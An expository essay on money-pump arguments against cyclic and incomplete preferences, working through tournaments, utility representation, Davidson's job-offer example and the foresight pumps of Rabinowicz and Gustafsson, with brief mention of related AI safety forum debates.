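# Money pumps against cyclic preferences over many goods

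## Goods, preferences and cycles

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent that makes it, that leaves the agent with what it started with, minus a payment. Philosophers and economists use the idea mainly in arguments about rationality, where they count exposure to a money pump against a pattern of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the idea to F. P. Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that a person whose preferences break certain axioms would buy a bet that loses money whatever happens. In 1955, Donald Davidson and his co-authors worked out the argument in more detail for cyclic preferences. An agent with such preferences might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever one it holds, there is another it would pay to have instead.

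### What it is to prefer one good to another

A good, or item, is anything the agent can hold and trade, such as a stamp, a cup of coffee or a job contract. A good is atomic if the agent can neither split it nor combine it with others. Job contracts are atomic for most people, who can hold one full-time post but not two half posts.

The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when it would give up B and a little money to get A. The most it would pay for the swap is its margin. This definition assumes that the agent would pay something to satisfy any strict preference. Nobody could pump an agent whose preferences were so faint that it would never pay a cent to satisfy them. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of the standard axioms of rational choice, excludes this case with the principle that whoever prefers A to B also prefers some slightly worsened version of A to B. The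 worsening can be any loss that the agent cares about, not only a loss of money.

An agent that would not pay to swap A for B or B for A may be indifferent, written A ∼ B, which means that it likes each good at least as much as the other. Or it may be unable to compare them, like someone who finds an apple and an orange too different to rank. Both agents refuse to pay, but a small change to one of the goods can distinguish them. If a coin is added to the apple, an indifferent agent takes the apple, while an agent that cannot compare the fruits still has no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Sparing one block of stone would hardly help that person decide.

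A preference set is the list of all an agent's pairwise preferences over a given collection of goods. It is complete if it includes a comparison for every pair. Many sensible people have incomplete preference sets. For example, a buyer who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

### Intransitive is not the same as cyclic

Preferences are transitive if, whenever the agent likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C. Transitivity can fail without a cycle of strict preferences. For example, a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth might be able to taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one. Given three cups with one, two and three lumps, the drinker is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. These preferences violate transitivity,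 but only one of them is strict, and a cycle of strict preferences needs more than one.

A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The same drinker has one if they also care about health and so prefer the cup with less sugar whenever two cups taste the same. They then prefer one lump to two and two to three for health, but three to one for taste.

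George Schumm's 1987 example of Christmas ornaments works in a similar way. Each of three boxes holds a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive to her, and she finds the two boxes otherwise equal. She prefers box 2 to box 3 only because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only because of its blue ball. Within each colour, her preferences follow the pattern of the first coffee example, with one difference she notices and two she does not. Together, these three mild failures of transitivity, one per colour, produce a full cycle.

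Between the tidy case and the cycle lie several patterns that break transitivity without closing the circle.

| Preferences over three goods | Transitive? | Contains a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | yes | no |
| A ≻ B, B ∼ C, C ∼ A | no | no |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A and C not compared | no | no |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ∼ A | no | no |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | no | yes |

An agent with the preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ∼ A will pay to trade C for B, and pay again to trade B for A. But it has no reason to pay to trade A for C, so the paid trades don't form a cycle. The Stanford entry still calls these preferences cyclic, because its definition requires only one strict preference in a closed loop. For trades at a price, a narrower definition that requires every preference in the loop to be strict is more useful.

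The gap does not make the agent safe, though. *Money-Pump Arguments* closes it by making A slightly worse. If the loss is small enough, the agent still prefers the worsened A to B, and if any loss at all breaks a tie, it now prefers C to the worsened A, which completes a cycle. But a loss may not always break a tie. A traveller could be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. *Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that ruling this out assumes part of transitivity, which the argument is meant to support. It replies that indifference that survives a small loss behaves like a missing comparison, which a different and more complex pump can exploit. Intransitive agents without a cycle may well be exploitable, then, but the case against them needs more premises than the case against agents with one.

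### Arrows and tournaments

Cycles are easier to see in a diagram with a point for each good and an arrow from one good to another whenever the agent would pay to swap the first for the second. So A ≻ B appears as an arrow from B to A, the direction of the trade. (Mathematicians often draw the arrow from the preferred good to the other, but reversing every arrow does not create or remove any cycles.) Two goods have no arrow between them if the agent is indifferent between them or cannot compare them. A preference cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point.

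If exactly one arrow joins each pair of goods, the diagram is a tournament, and the agent strictly prefers one good to the other in every pair. The name comes from sport. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Tournament* describes the structure as the outcome of a competition whose rules forbid draws.

The middle rows of the table above cannot occur in a tournament. Suppose that transitivity fails, so that A ≻ B and B ≻ C but not A ≻ C. A tournament has no draws, so the agent must prefer C to A, which completes a cycle of three goods. Conversely, a cycle of any length rules out transitivity, because applying transitivity around the cycle would give A ≻ A, which is impossible. A tournament is therefore intransitive exactly when it contains a cycle, and any tournament with a longer cycle also has a cycle of three goods.

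With three goods there are three pairs, and each pair can go two ways, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tournaments.

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | B ≻ C | A ≻ C | order A, B, C |
| A ≻ B | C ≻ B | A ≻ C | order A, C, B |
| B ≻ A | B ≻ C | A ≻ C | order B, A, C |
| B ≻ A | B ≻ C | C ≻ A | order B, C, A |
| A ≻ B | C ≻ B | C ≻ A | order C, A, B |
| B ≻ A | C ≻ B | C ≻ A | order C, B, A |
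| A ≻ B | B ≻ C | C ≻ A | cycle |
| B ≻ A | C ≻ B | A ≻ C | cycle |

Six of the eight are plain rankings, one for each way of putting three goods in order. The other two are the same circle run in opposite directions:

```
   A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A            A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A

         A                        A
       ↗   ↘                    ↙   ↖
      B  ←  C                  B  →  C
```

### Why only preferences without cycles fit numbers

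Economists usually describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to each good so that preferred goods get higher numbers. No utility function can represent a cycle. If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, then A's number must be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, so A's number would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible.

If there are finitely many goods and no cycle, suitable numbers always exist. A route that starts at any good and follows the arrows can never return to a good it has already passed, so it must eventually stop at a good that the agent would not pay to exchange for any other. That good gets the highest number. It is then removed, and the process is repeated with the remaining goods, each time assigning the next number down. Whenever A ≻ B, the arrow from B to A prevents a route from stopping at B while A remains, so A is removed before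 B and gets the higher number.

In a tournament without cycles, the agent prefers A to B if and only if A has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 100, 7, −4. If a finite set of goods includes ties, an exact fit also gives equal numbers to goods between which the agent is indifferent, and this requires complete and transitive preferences. The absence of cycles guarantees only that the goods can be numbered so that a preferred good always has the higher number. For example, if A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ∼ A, then A, B and C can be numbered 3, 2 and 1, even though the agent is indifferent between A and C.

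One repair is to add a threshold below which the agent does not register a difference. This works for the coffee drinker who cares only about taste if the cups are numbered by their lumps and the threshold is one and a half. A fixed threshold cannot represent A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ∼ A, because if A exceeds B and B exceeds C by more than the threshold, then A also exceeds C by more than the threshold. These preferences need a threshold that varies from pair to pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a finite preference set has a representation with such a variable threshold exactly when it is free of cycles. Cyclic preferences therefore have no such representation, even though each threshold can be chosen to fit its pair.

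If the collection of goods is infinite, complete and transitive preferences cannot always be represented by assigning a real number to each good. In the standard counterexample, which Gérard Debreu gave in 1954, an agent treats any gain in one respect, however small, as outweighing every gain in another.

The numbers matter for money pumps because an agent with a number for each good pays only to trade for a good with a higher number, and no series of such trades can end with the good it started with. Cyclic preferences can't be represented by such numbers, so an agent that has them can trade for a good it prefers at every step and still return to the good it started with.

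### Two meanings of "almost all"

How common cycles are is a question about the whole space of possible preferences. Mathematicians answer such questions with the phrase "almost all", which has two meanings.

"Almost all" can refer to a share that tends to 1 as something grows. For instance, almost all long numeric codes contain a 7. The share is about 34% for four-digit codes, 88% for twenty-digit codes and 99.997% for hundred-digit codes. Some codes of every length lack a 7. The claim is only about the limit, so it can be true even if the share is low for short codes. For preferences, the thing that grows is the number of goods.

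"Almost all" can also mean everything except a set of volume zero. For example, almost all the points where a dart could land on a board miss the vertical line through its centre. The line contains infinitely many points, but it has no width and therefore no area. The share of exceptions is exactly zero, rather than approaching zero as some number grows. This meaning suits preferences described by quantities, such as how much of one good the agent would accept for a unit of another. It doesn't suit tournaments on a fixed number of atomic goods, because there are only finitely many of them, and if all count equally, none has volume zero.

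Both meanings depend on a rule for drawing cases, and the choice of rule can determine the answer. The usual rule for a random tournament, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, chooses the direction of each arrow independently and with equal chances. The eight tournaments on three goods are then equally likely, and two of them are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 25%. If the agent instead draws a random number for each good and prefers the good with the higher number, cycles never occur. If the agent has an underlying ranking A, B, C and judges each pair in line with it nine times out of ten, the chance of a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

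Whether a set of preferences with zero volume is negligible also depends on how preferences are distributed. People who quote exchange rates in round numbers cluster at particular rates, so a set with zero volume can still include a non-negligible share of them.

The even-odds rule is a sensible default for measuring what share of possible preferences contain cycles, because it makes every tournament equally likely, but it is a poor guess about how people form their preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa is surely more likely than not to prefer tea to cocoa, whereas a coin toss for each pair gives that preference only an even chance.

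For each kind of agent, we need to know whether the pump works, what assumptions it requires, and how common exposed agents of that kind are. The professor with three job offers decides on each trade as it is offered, while a more careful agent sees the whole series in advance. Another agent has randomly drawn preferences over many goods. Others hold several goods at once, trade goods by quantity, or accept shares and lottery tickets. Shoppers face market prices instead of a lone exploiter. The evidence on cycles outside the thought experiments comes from committees, people and language models.

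## A professor with three job offers

The first published money pump for a preference cycle is a story about academic hiring. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with inspiring it. In the story, a cynical department head offers Mr S. a choice of three posts.

| Post | Rank | Salary |
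|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

Each of Mr S.'s preferences rests on a common kind of reason. He prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs $500 of salary. But he prefers C to A because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

The department head remarks that Mr S. prefers B to C and offers him the associate post for a small consideration. Mr S. pays him $25. The department head then offers the full professorship on similar terms, and Mr S. pays another $25. As Mr S. walks away satisfied, the department head calls him back and says that he would surely rather have C than A, and that this can be arranged too. The story ends there, with two payments made and a third proposed. *Money-Pump Arguments* completes the cycle in its retelling, where a dean collects $20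 three times and the professor ends up with his original contract, $60 poorer.

### What one lap can take

If Mr S. pays $25 for the last trade as well, the ledger looks like this.

| Trade | Post held afterwards | Cash, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | C | $0 |
| C for B | B | −$25 |
| B for A | A | −$50 |
| A for C | C | −$75 |

The price of $25 is arbitrary. An exploiter who knew Mr S. well could charge him his full margin on every trade, and so take up to the sum of the margins in one lap. Suppose the contracts run for one year, and Mr S. values a single step in rank at $600 but the double step from assistant to full professor at only $900. His margin for B over C is then $600 − $500 = $100, and so is his margin for A over B. His margin for C over A is $1,000 − $900 = $100, so the exploiter can take up to $300 per lap.

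The salaries cancel out of this total, since Mr S. gives up $500 twice and gets $1,000 back. This leaves 600 + 600 − 900, the amount by which the two single steps, valued separately, exceed the double step. If he valued the double step at $1,200, the margins would add up to zero, so they could not all be positive and there would be no cycle. This pump therefore doesn't work on a professor who puts a fixed dollar value on each rank.

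The professor loses as much on each later trip around the cycle as on the first only if he remains willing to pay the same amount for each swap. After enough trips he may start to need the money, and once a step in rank is worth less than $500 to him, his preferences are no longer cyclic.

### No post to settle on

Davidson and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on the department head. They take a rational choice to be one where the agent prefers no other alternative to the one chosen. Mr S. cannot make such a choice, because for each post there is another he prefers. If they are right, his preferences are defective whether or not anyone offers him a trade.

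In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy objects to this argument on the ground that Mr S. is unable to settle only if his preferences between two posts carry over to the choice among all three. He might prefer C to A when those are the only posts on offer, and still have a settled favourite when all three are.

Other rules of choice avoid the deadlock even if the pairwise preferences do carry over. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers one, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which eliminates an option only if the agent prefers some rival both to that option and to everything the option beats. Mr S. prefers C to A, but A beats B and C doesn't, so A survives. By the same reasoning B and C survive too, and he may pick any of the three. The deadlock therefore depends on the 1955 definition of rational choice, which someone sympathetic to cycles need not accept. The pump works without that definition,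 because the department head never offers more than two posts at once.

### What the pump takes for granted

The pump works only if Mr S. holds one post at a time, judges each trade by itself, keeps the same preferences throughout, and is willing to pay some amount to trade for a post he prefers.

Assuming that Mr S. can hold only one post at a time is harmless because the jobs are full-time. He gives C back when he takes B, so the department head can sell it to him again later. Someone who could keep both goods might not want to trade at all, and a section below covers such agents.

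Judging each trade by itself is a stronger assumption. At the last offer, Mr S. compares the full professorship with the assistant post less $25. He ignores the earlier trades that led him to pay for a post he held that morning. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this myopic choice. An agent that foresees the whole series of offers can avoid this pump, as the next section explains.

The assumption of steady preferences is easy to overlook because the trades happen one after another. Each trade might reflect a momentary ranking with no cycle in it. Someone who moves to the coast, tires of it and moves home again has paid two removal bills to end up where they began, but that doesn't make them a money pump. Davidson and colleagues raise this difficulty and reply that a preference is best understood as a disposition that lasts over a period, with particular choices only as evidence of it. If it turned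 out that Mr S. had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices, they would reconsider their verdict. So a list of trades isn't enough to show that someone's preferences are cyclic. We also need some reason to think that Mr S. would still have paid to exchange C for B at the time he paid to exchange A for C.

### Whether some payment is always small enough

The margin depends on the principle from the previous section that someone who prefers one option to another would still prefer it with some small loss attached. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this principle the Unidimensional Continuity of Preference and treats it as a requirement of rationality.

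*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short forum post, argues that a small enough payment need not exist. If a dollar is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of a dollar. But that chance has to come from a physical process, such as a run of coin tosses, and no physical process can produce arbitrarily small chances. An agent's preference could therefore be too weak to justify even the smallest price anyone can charge. A commenter suggested using a cheap lottery ticket, with the agent paying a dollar only if the ticket won. The reply was that one chance in a billion seems small to us, but whether it is small enough depends only on the agent's preferences.

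The objection is sound, but it doesn't show much. The post concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among all the goods. The remaining difference is that the agent with cyclic preferences would trade around the cycle for free as often as anyone liked, provided trading took no time or effort that it minded losing.

Mr S. would have trouble using this defence, because his preferences already trade rank against money. For no payment to be small enough, a step in rank would have to be worth more than $500 to him but not a cent more. The defence is more believable for an agent that always compares money first and lets other considerations decide only between equal sums. It could have cyclic preferences among three equally paid posts and never pay to move between them. The exploiter would have to find something else that the agent minded losing less,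 such as a few minutes of its time. If there is no such thing, the agent is still irrational according to the continuity principle, but it loses nothing to the pump.

### The same post on a different day

Mr S.'s preferences may not be cyclic. The assistant post he holds after three trades comes later than the one he held at the start. If these are different goods, C₁ at the start and C₂ at the end, his preferences are C₂ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C₁, which is an ordinary ranking.

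Davidson and colleagues cannot easily reject this manoeuvre, since they use it themselves. A critic of transitivity might point out that someone can prefer x to y and y to z at one time, and reasonably prefer z to x at another. Davidson and colleagues reply that x at the earlier time and x at the later time are different alternatives. Without a limit, this reply would protect transitivity from every possible counterexample, including Mr S. Their account of preferences as lasting dispositions provides that limit. Mr S. prefers C to A throughout the period, so no change in him justifies treating either job as a new alternative.

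A more general limit comes from the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Under this principle, two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. The book applies it to a holidaymaker who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home seems to be a different outcome depending on which trip he turned down. On the book's view, he can't rationally care about that difference in itself, but he can rationally care about being a coward, which he would be if he stayed at home to avoid the mountains. So "at home, a coward" and "at home, not a coward" count as different outcomes, and the cycle disappears. It returns if he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home without being a coward.

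By this rule, the assistant post on Monday and the assistant post on Wednesday are the same good, because no sensible person would care about the difference. But applying the rule requires deciding which differences a rational person may care about, and that is partly a judgement about values. This conflicts with the aim of Davidson and his co-authors, who wanted conditions of rationality that were purely formal and did not favour any particular values.

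The question came up again on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, a post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT). A commenter said that decision theory is only about outward behaviour. Thornley replied with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it is wasting money. If they are about whole sequences of trades, it may be buying the sequence it likes best. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so we have to settle what the preferences are about before we can call the payments a loss.

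Preferences over whole histories can justify any series of trades, because the agent might like the history containing those trades best. We therefore can't use such preferences to criticise anyone. But cyclic preferences can also be about a later outcome, rather than whole histories or passing states. Suppose that all three of Mr S.'s contracts start in September and he trades them in June. He cares about which post he will hold in September and about his money. After trading once around the cycle, he is due to hold the same post as before and has $75 less. Unless he values the trading itself, he is worse off by his own standards.

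### When one link is a tie

Every preference in the cycle so far has been strict. If Mr S. instead values the double step in rank at exactly $1,000, he is indifferent between A and C and has no reason to make the last trade.

The exploiter can offer Mr S. C plus $1 in exchange for A. If any bonus breaks a tie, he accepts, and with the same margins as before, the exploiter can still take up to $100 + $100 − $1 = $199 per lap. A longer loop works the same way, with a bonus at each tie and a charge at each strict preference. It makes a profit whenever the bonuses add up to less than the margins, so if bonuses can be arbitrarily small, a single strict preference in a loop of ties is enough. The method in the previous section made A slightly worse instead of adding a bonus to C.

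Davidson and colleagues consider a related case, a long series of goods in which each seems equal to the next, although the first is clearly better than the last. Someone who holds neighbouring goods to be equal will swap each for the next and finish with the worst. The 1955 paper concludes that a rational person need only accept that there is a difference in value somewhere along the series, even if he can't detect one between any two neighbours.

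Bonuses don't work when a tie remains after they are added, as with the trips to Austin and Boston in the previous section. In 2010 Johan Gustafsson proposed an argument that doesn't need bonuses. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, called it the most interesting attempt so far to extend the pump to preferences that are intransitive but contain no strict cycle. Gustafsson's argument replaces the goods with lotteries. In the version in his later book, *Money-Pump Arguments*, exactly one of three events will happen, and each lottery assigns a good to each event.

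| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B | C |
| Lottery 2 | B | C | A |
| Lottery 3 | C | A | B |

The argument relies on a dominance principle. A rational agent prefers one lottery to another if its prize is at least as good in every event and strictly better in some event with nonzero probability. Let A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ∼ A. Lottery 1 beats Lottery 2 in the first two events, because A beats B and B beats C, and ties in the last. Lottery 2 beats Lottery 3 in the first and last events and ties in the other. Lottery 3 beats Lottery 1 in the last two events and ties in the first. So Mr S. strictly prefers Lottery 1 to Lottery 2, Lottery 2 to Lottery 3, and Lottery 3 to Lottery 1, and the department head can charge him for moving between them.

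*Money-Pump Arguments* points out that the usual counterexamples to transitivity, such as the two trips, are not counterexamples to dominance, so the argument doesn't assume its conclusion. Mr S. can still reject dominance. If the events are equally likely, each lottery gives him one chance in three of each post. If he cares only about those chances, he would see the three lotteries as identical and refuse to pay to swap one for another. But he would then have to explain what is wrong with a lottery that is never worse and sometimes better.

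### When one link is missing

Suppose instead that Mr S. can't compare A and C at all. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, and therefore does not require transitive ones. It requires only Suzumura consistency. Roughly, this rules out any loop of goods in which the agent likes each good at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Mr S. passes this test because he has no preference linking A and C to complete the loop. He would fail if he were indifferent between them, since a tie would complete it.

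The kind of gap may also matter. Someone choosing between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law may be unwilling to judge either at least as good as the other. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes having no preference between the careers from its being indeterminate what the preference is. The paper holds that the money-pump argument for transitivity depends on which account is right. For example, if some ways of settling Mr S.'s preference between A and C would complete a cycle and others would not, then it is indeterminate whether he has a cycle.

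Even if Mr S. has no preference between A and C, the department head can try to exploit him. Mr S. has paid $50 to get from C to A. If he is then offered C for A at no charge, he has no objection to the trade, and accepting would leave him with C again but $50 poorer. But he doesn't have to accept. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this kind of pump non-forcing because at some step the agent may decline without acting irrationally.

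EJT builds a defence on that freedom. The post argues against a common claim in writing on AI safety, that theorems show that any agent is open to sure losses unless it maximises expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances). Doing so requires complete preferences. The post describes an agent that can't compare a Fabergé egg with its long-lost wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg. This agent might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can prevent this with a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar. The policy also stops the department head. Mr S. turned down B when he took A, and C is worse than B, so he declines C.

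EJT argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows the offers in advance, works backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy did make the agent act against its preferences. The agent has turned down X, so the policy forbids it from choosing Y, which it likes less than X. It must then choose Z, even though it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it likes both Y and Z less than X, so if it had looked ahead, it would have kept X.

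The owner of the egg fits these conditions, but Mr S. doesn't, because he prefers A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Suppose he may take A now, or wait and then choose between B and C. If he waits, the policy forbids B and leaves him with C, which he likes less than B. The policy can protect him from the department head, but he may have to act against one of his preferences to follow it.

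*Money-Pump Arguments* describes the Precaution Money Pump, which is designed to force a decision. Adapted to the egg, it consists of four offers that the owner knows about from the beginning. Each later offer comes only if the owner refuses the one before.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for a slightly damaged album.

An owner who refuses every offer keeps the egg without paying anything. But the book defends a rule of caution against going on to a later choice that might leave you with something worse than you can have now and can't get you anything better. At offer 4 the owner might take the damaged album, so a cautious owner takes the undamaged one at offer 3. Offer 2 is then in effect a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, which the owner can't compare, so they might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore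 risks a loss of $2, with no prospect of anything better than the egg minus $1, so the cautious owner accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar.

EJT answers that an owner with the policy has no need for caution. Once it has refused the good album, it will never accept the damaged one, so it can turn down every offer and keep the egg. The book's objection is that options already passed up are sunk costs, and only what the agent can still get should count. This is a serious point about rationality, but it doesn't show that capable agents will ignore what they have turned down, and they have a good reason not to. Another commenter objected that an agent with this policy and a memory will come to look like one with complete preferences. It may well, but the order of the offers would then determine how it filled each gap in its preferences.

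*Why Not Subagents?* describes a different kind of loss. John Wentworth, one of its authors, had earlier argued that agents with missing comparisons needn't do badly. He returned to the question after Thornley proposed, in a contest entry, that incomplete preferences could help keep AI systems open to being shut down. The new post reverses Wentworth's earlier view with an example in which two friends must share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can veto a change. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and can't compare anchovy with either. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom.

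They would do better with a contract signed in advance. With some probability John gives up his veto, and with some other probability David gives up his. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which suits both. The post concludes that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them. It also lists weaknesses in the argument. The friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they must agree about which offers are likely.

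John and David miss a gain they could have had, though no exploiter takes anything from them. EJT attributes this loss to the way they decide. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he objects that it considers only one rule, a short-sighted veto on any trade that either friend dislikes. An agent that follows this rule will refuse to swap A for B even if it could then swap B for A plus a bonus. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* works out an alternative called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which has the agent choose among whole plans instead of single trades. The paper derives conditions under which an agent that still has gaps in its preferences avoids courses of action that foreseeably leave it worse off.

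## An agent that sees the trades coming

Mr S. lost money because he treated each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the department head gives him the full list of offers in advance and he believes it. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that we can learn something about his preferences only from a pump of this kind. Anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do, so a loss that depends on Mr S. not knowing which offers are coming need not reflect badly on him.

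The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that an agent who knew which trades were coming would see where they were heading and refuse to go on. By the late 1990s this had become the common view.

### Working back from the last offer

Mr S. starts with the full professorship, A, and his preferences are still A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. For simplicity, only the last trade costs him anything, and A⁻ stands for A minus $25. He would pay more than $25 to have A rather than B, so he prefers A⁻ to B. He presumably also prefers C to A⁻, since he prefers C to A. The department head will offer him C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B. If Mr S. refuses any offer, the series ends.

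Backward induction means choosing now by first working out what one would choose at each later step, starting from the last.

| Offer | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A⁻ for B (last) | A⁻ | B | accept |
| B for C | A⁻, because he would accept the last offer | C | refuse |
| C for A (first) | C, because he would refuse B | A | accept |

So Mr S. swaps A for C, turns down B, and ends up an assistant professor who has paid nothing. He prefers B to C, but he turns B down because he knows he wouldn't keep it.

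This also holds for more than three goods. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) gives a short argument that covers every pump in which a refusal ends the series. An agent that predicts its own choices correctly knows at the first trade what it will finally hold. It makes that trade only if it prefers the final holding to the present one. So it can't finish with its original good minus a payment.

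However, the agent has to predict its own choices as well as the offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a "naive" chooser that surveys all the possible outcomes, picks an acceptable one and starts on a plan to reach it without asking whether it will follow the plan through. Mr S. might plan to end up with B. He accepts C and then B, as planned, but the department head then offers him A⁻, which he prefers to B, so he accepts that too and pays.

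### An exploiter who repeats his offers

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but in the autumn of 1997 he found one that works even against an agent with foresight. In this version, the department head makes three offers whatever happens, and if Mr S. refuses one, the head repeats it at the next stage. Mr S.'s final position depends only on how many offers he accepts: A if none, C if one, B if two, and A⁻ if all three.

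At the last stage Mr S. accepts whatever trade he is offered, since it gives him something he prefers and nothing comes after it. At the middle stage he knows this, so he also accepts, because accepting means making one more trade in total than refusing would, and one more trade always takes him to something he prefers. At the first stage, he expects to accept both later offers whatever he does now, so he will end with A⁻ after three trades if he accepts and with B after two if he refuses. He prefers A⁻, so he accepts, and by the end he has paid $25 for the post he started with. Rabinowicz proves the same result for cycles of any length and any number of laps, as long as the payments are never large enough in total to reverse a preference.

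The weak point is that Mr S. must trust himself to choose well later. He concludes by backward induction that he should accept the first offer, but to work that out he has to predict what he would do after refusing it. By the same reasoning, refusing would be irrational, so it is unclear why he should expect to choose well after doing so.

This doubt can stop the pump. Suppose Mr S. expects that if he accepts the first offer, he will then irrationally refuse the other two and be left with C. If he refuses the first offer, he expects to choose rationally, accept the other two and end with B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses the first offer, and the department head gets nothing. His expectations are consistent, because accepting the first offer would be irrational and he expects to become irrational only after an irrational choice.

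Rabinowicz's answer in 2000 was that in a short series an agent with firm confidence in its own reasoning could dismiss a past lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), replies that not every agent has such confidence, and that two lapses in a row look more like a habit. (Dougherty also accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking that the problem arises for repeated offers at all. But the passage he quotes is about the ordinary pump, where a refusal ends the series.)

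### Paying at the first offer

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the problem by rearranging the offers. Mr S. keeps A unless he accepts an offer, and the series ends as soon as he accepts one.

1. Pay $25 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If Mr S. reached the offer of C, he would accept it, because he prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B when the department head offered it. Refusing to pay the $25 at the start would therefore leave him with B, and he prefers A⁻ to B. So he pays at the first offer, although he could have kept his job without paying by refusing all three offers.

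Only an agent that looks ahead falls for this. The short-sighted Mr S. of the previous section would refuse to pay for a post he already had, refuse B because he prefers A, and then accept C, which leaves him better off by his own standards without having paid anything. Repeated offers work on him with or without foresight. To use the upfront pump, the exploiter needs to know how his victim reasons and to convince him that the offers of B and C will come.

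The upfront pump needs a weaker assumption about trust because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, who call such problems BI-terminating, prove the result by contradiction. Suppose that refusing to pay is rational. Then Mr S. has made no irrational choice when he is offered B, so he has no reason to distrust himself. Suppose that refusing B is rational too. Then he has still made no irrational choice when he is offered C, and he accepts it. But he could have foreseen that, and he prefers B to C, so refusing B was a mistake. A rational Mr S. would therefore take B. He could have foreseen this too when the department head asked for the $25, and he prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing to pay was a mistake.

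This proof doesn't depend on what Mr S. would do after a mistake. He has to trust his later judgement only while his earlier choices give him no reason to doubt it. The same proof fails for repeated offers, because accepting the first offer leads to further choices. If accepting it might be a mistake, we can't say what Mr S. would do next.

The fee can be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a list of 100,000,002 offers that opens with A for $1,000,000.02. The offers then move around the cycle, each one cent lower than the last, and end with A for three cents, B for two and C for one. If Mr S. will always pay one cent more to move one place around the cycle, he pays the million. But he must keep these preferences at every price on the list, and a man earning $5,000 a year surely wouldn't. The example is therefore better taken as a point about the logic than as a practical danger.

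### Cycles of any length

The upfront pump extends to longer cycles. For example, an agent may hold A and have the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E ≻ A. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B, then C, D and E, moving to the next good after each refusal.

| Offer in exchange for A | If the agent accepts, it ends with | If the agent refuses, it ends with | Choice |
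|---|---|---|---|
| E (last) | E | A | accept |
| D | D | E | accept |
| C | C | D | accept |
| B | B | C | accept |
| A⁻ (first) | A⁻ | B | accept and pay |

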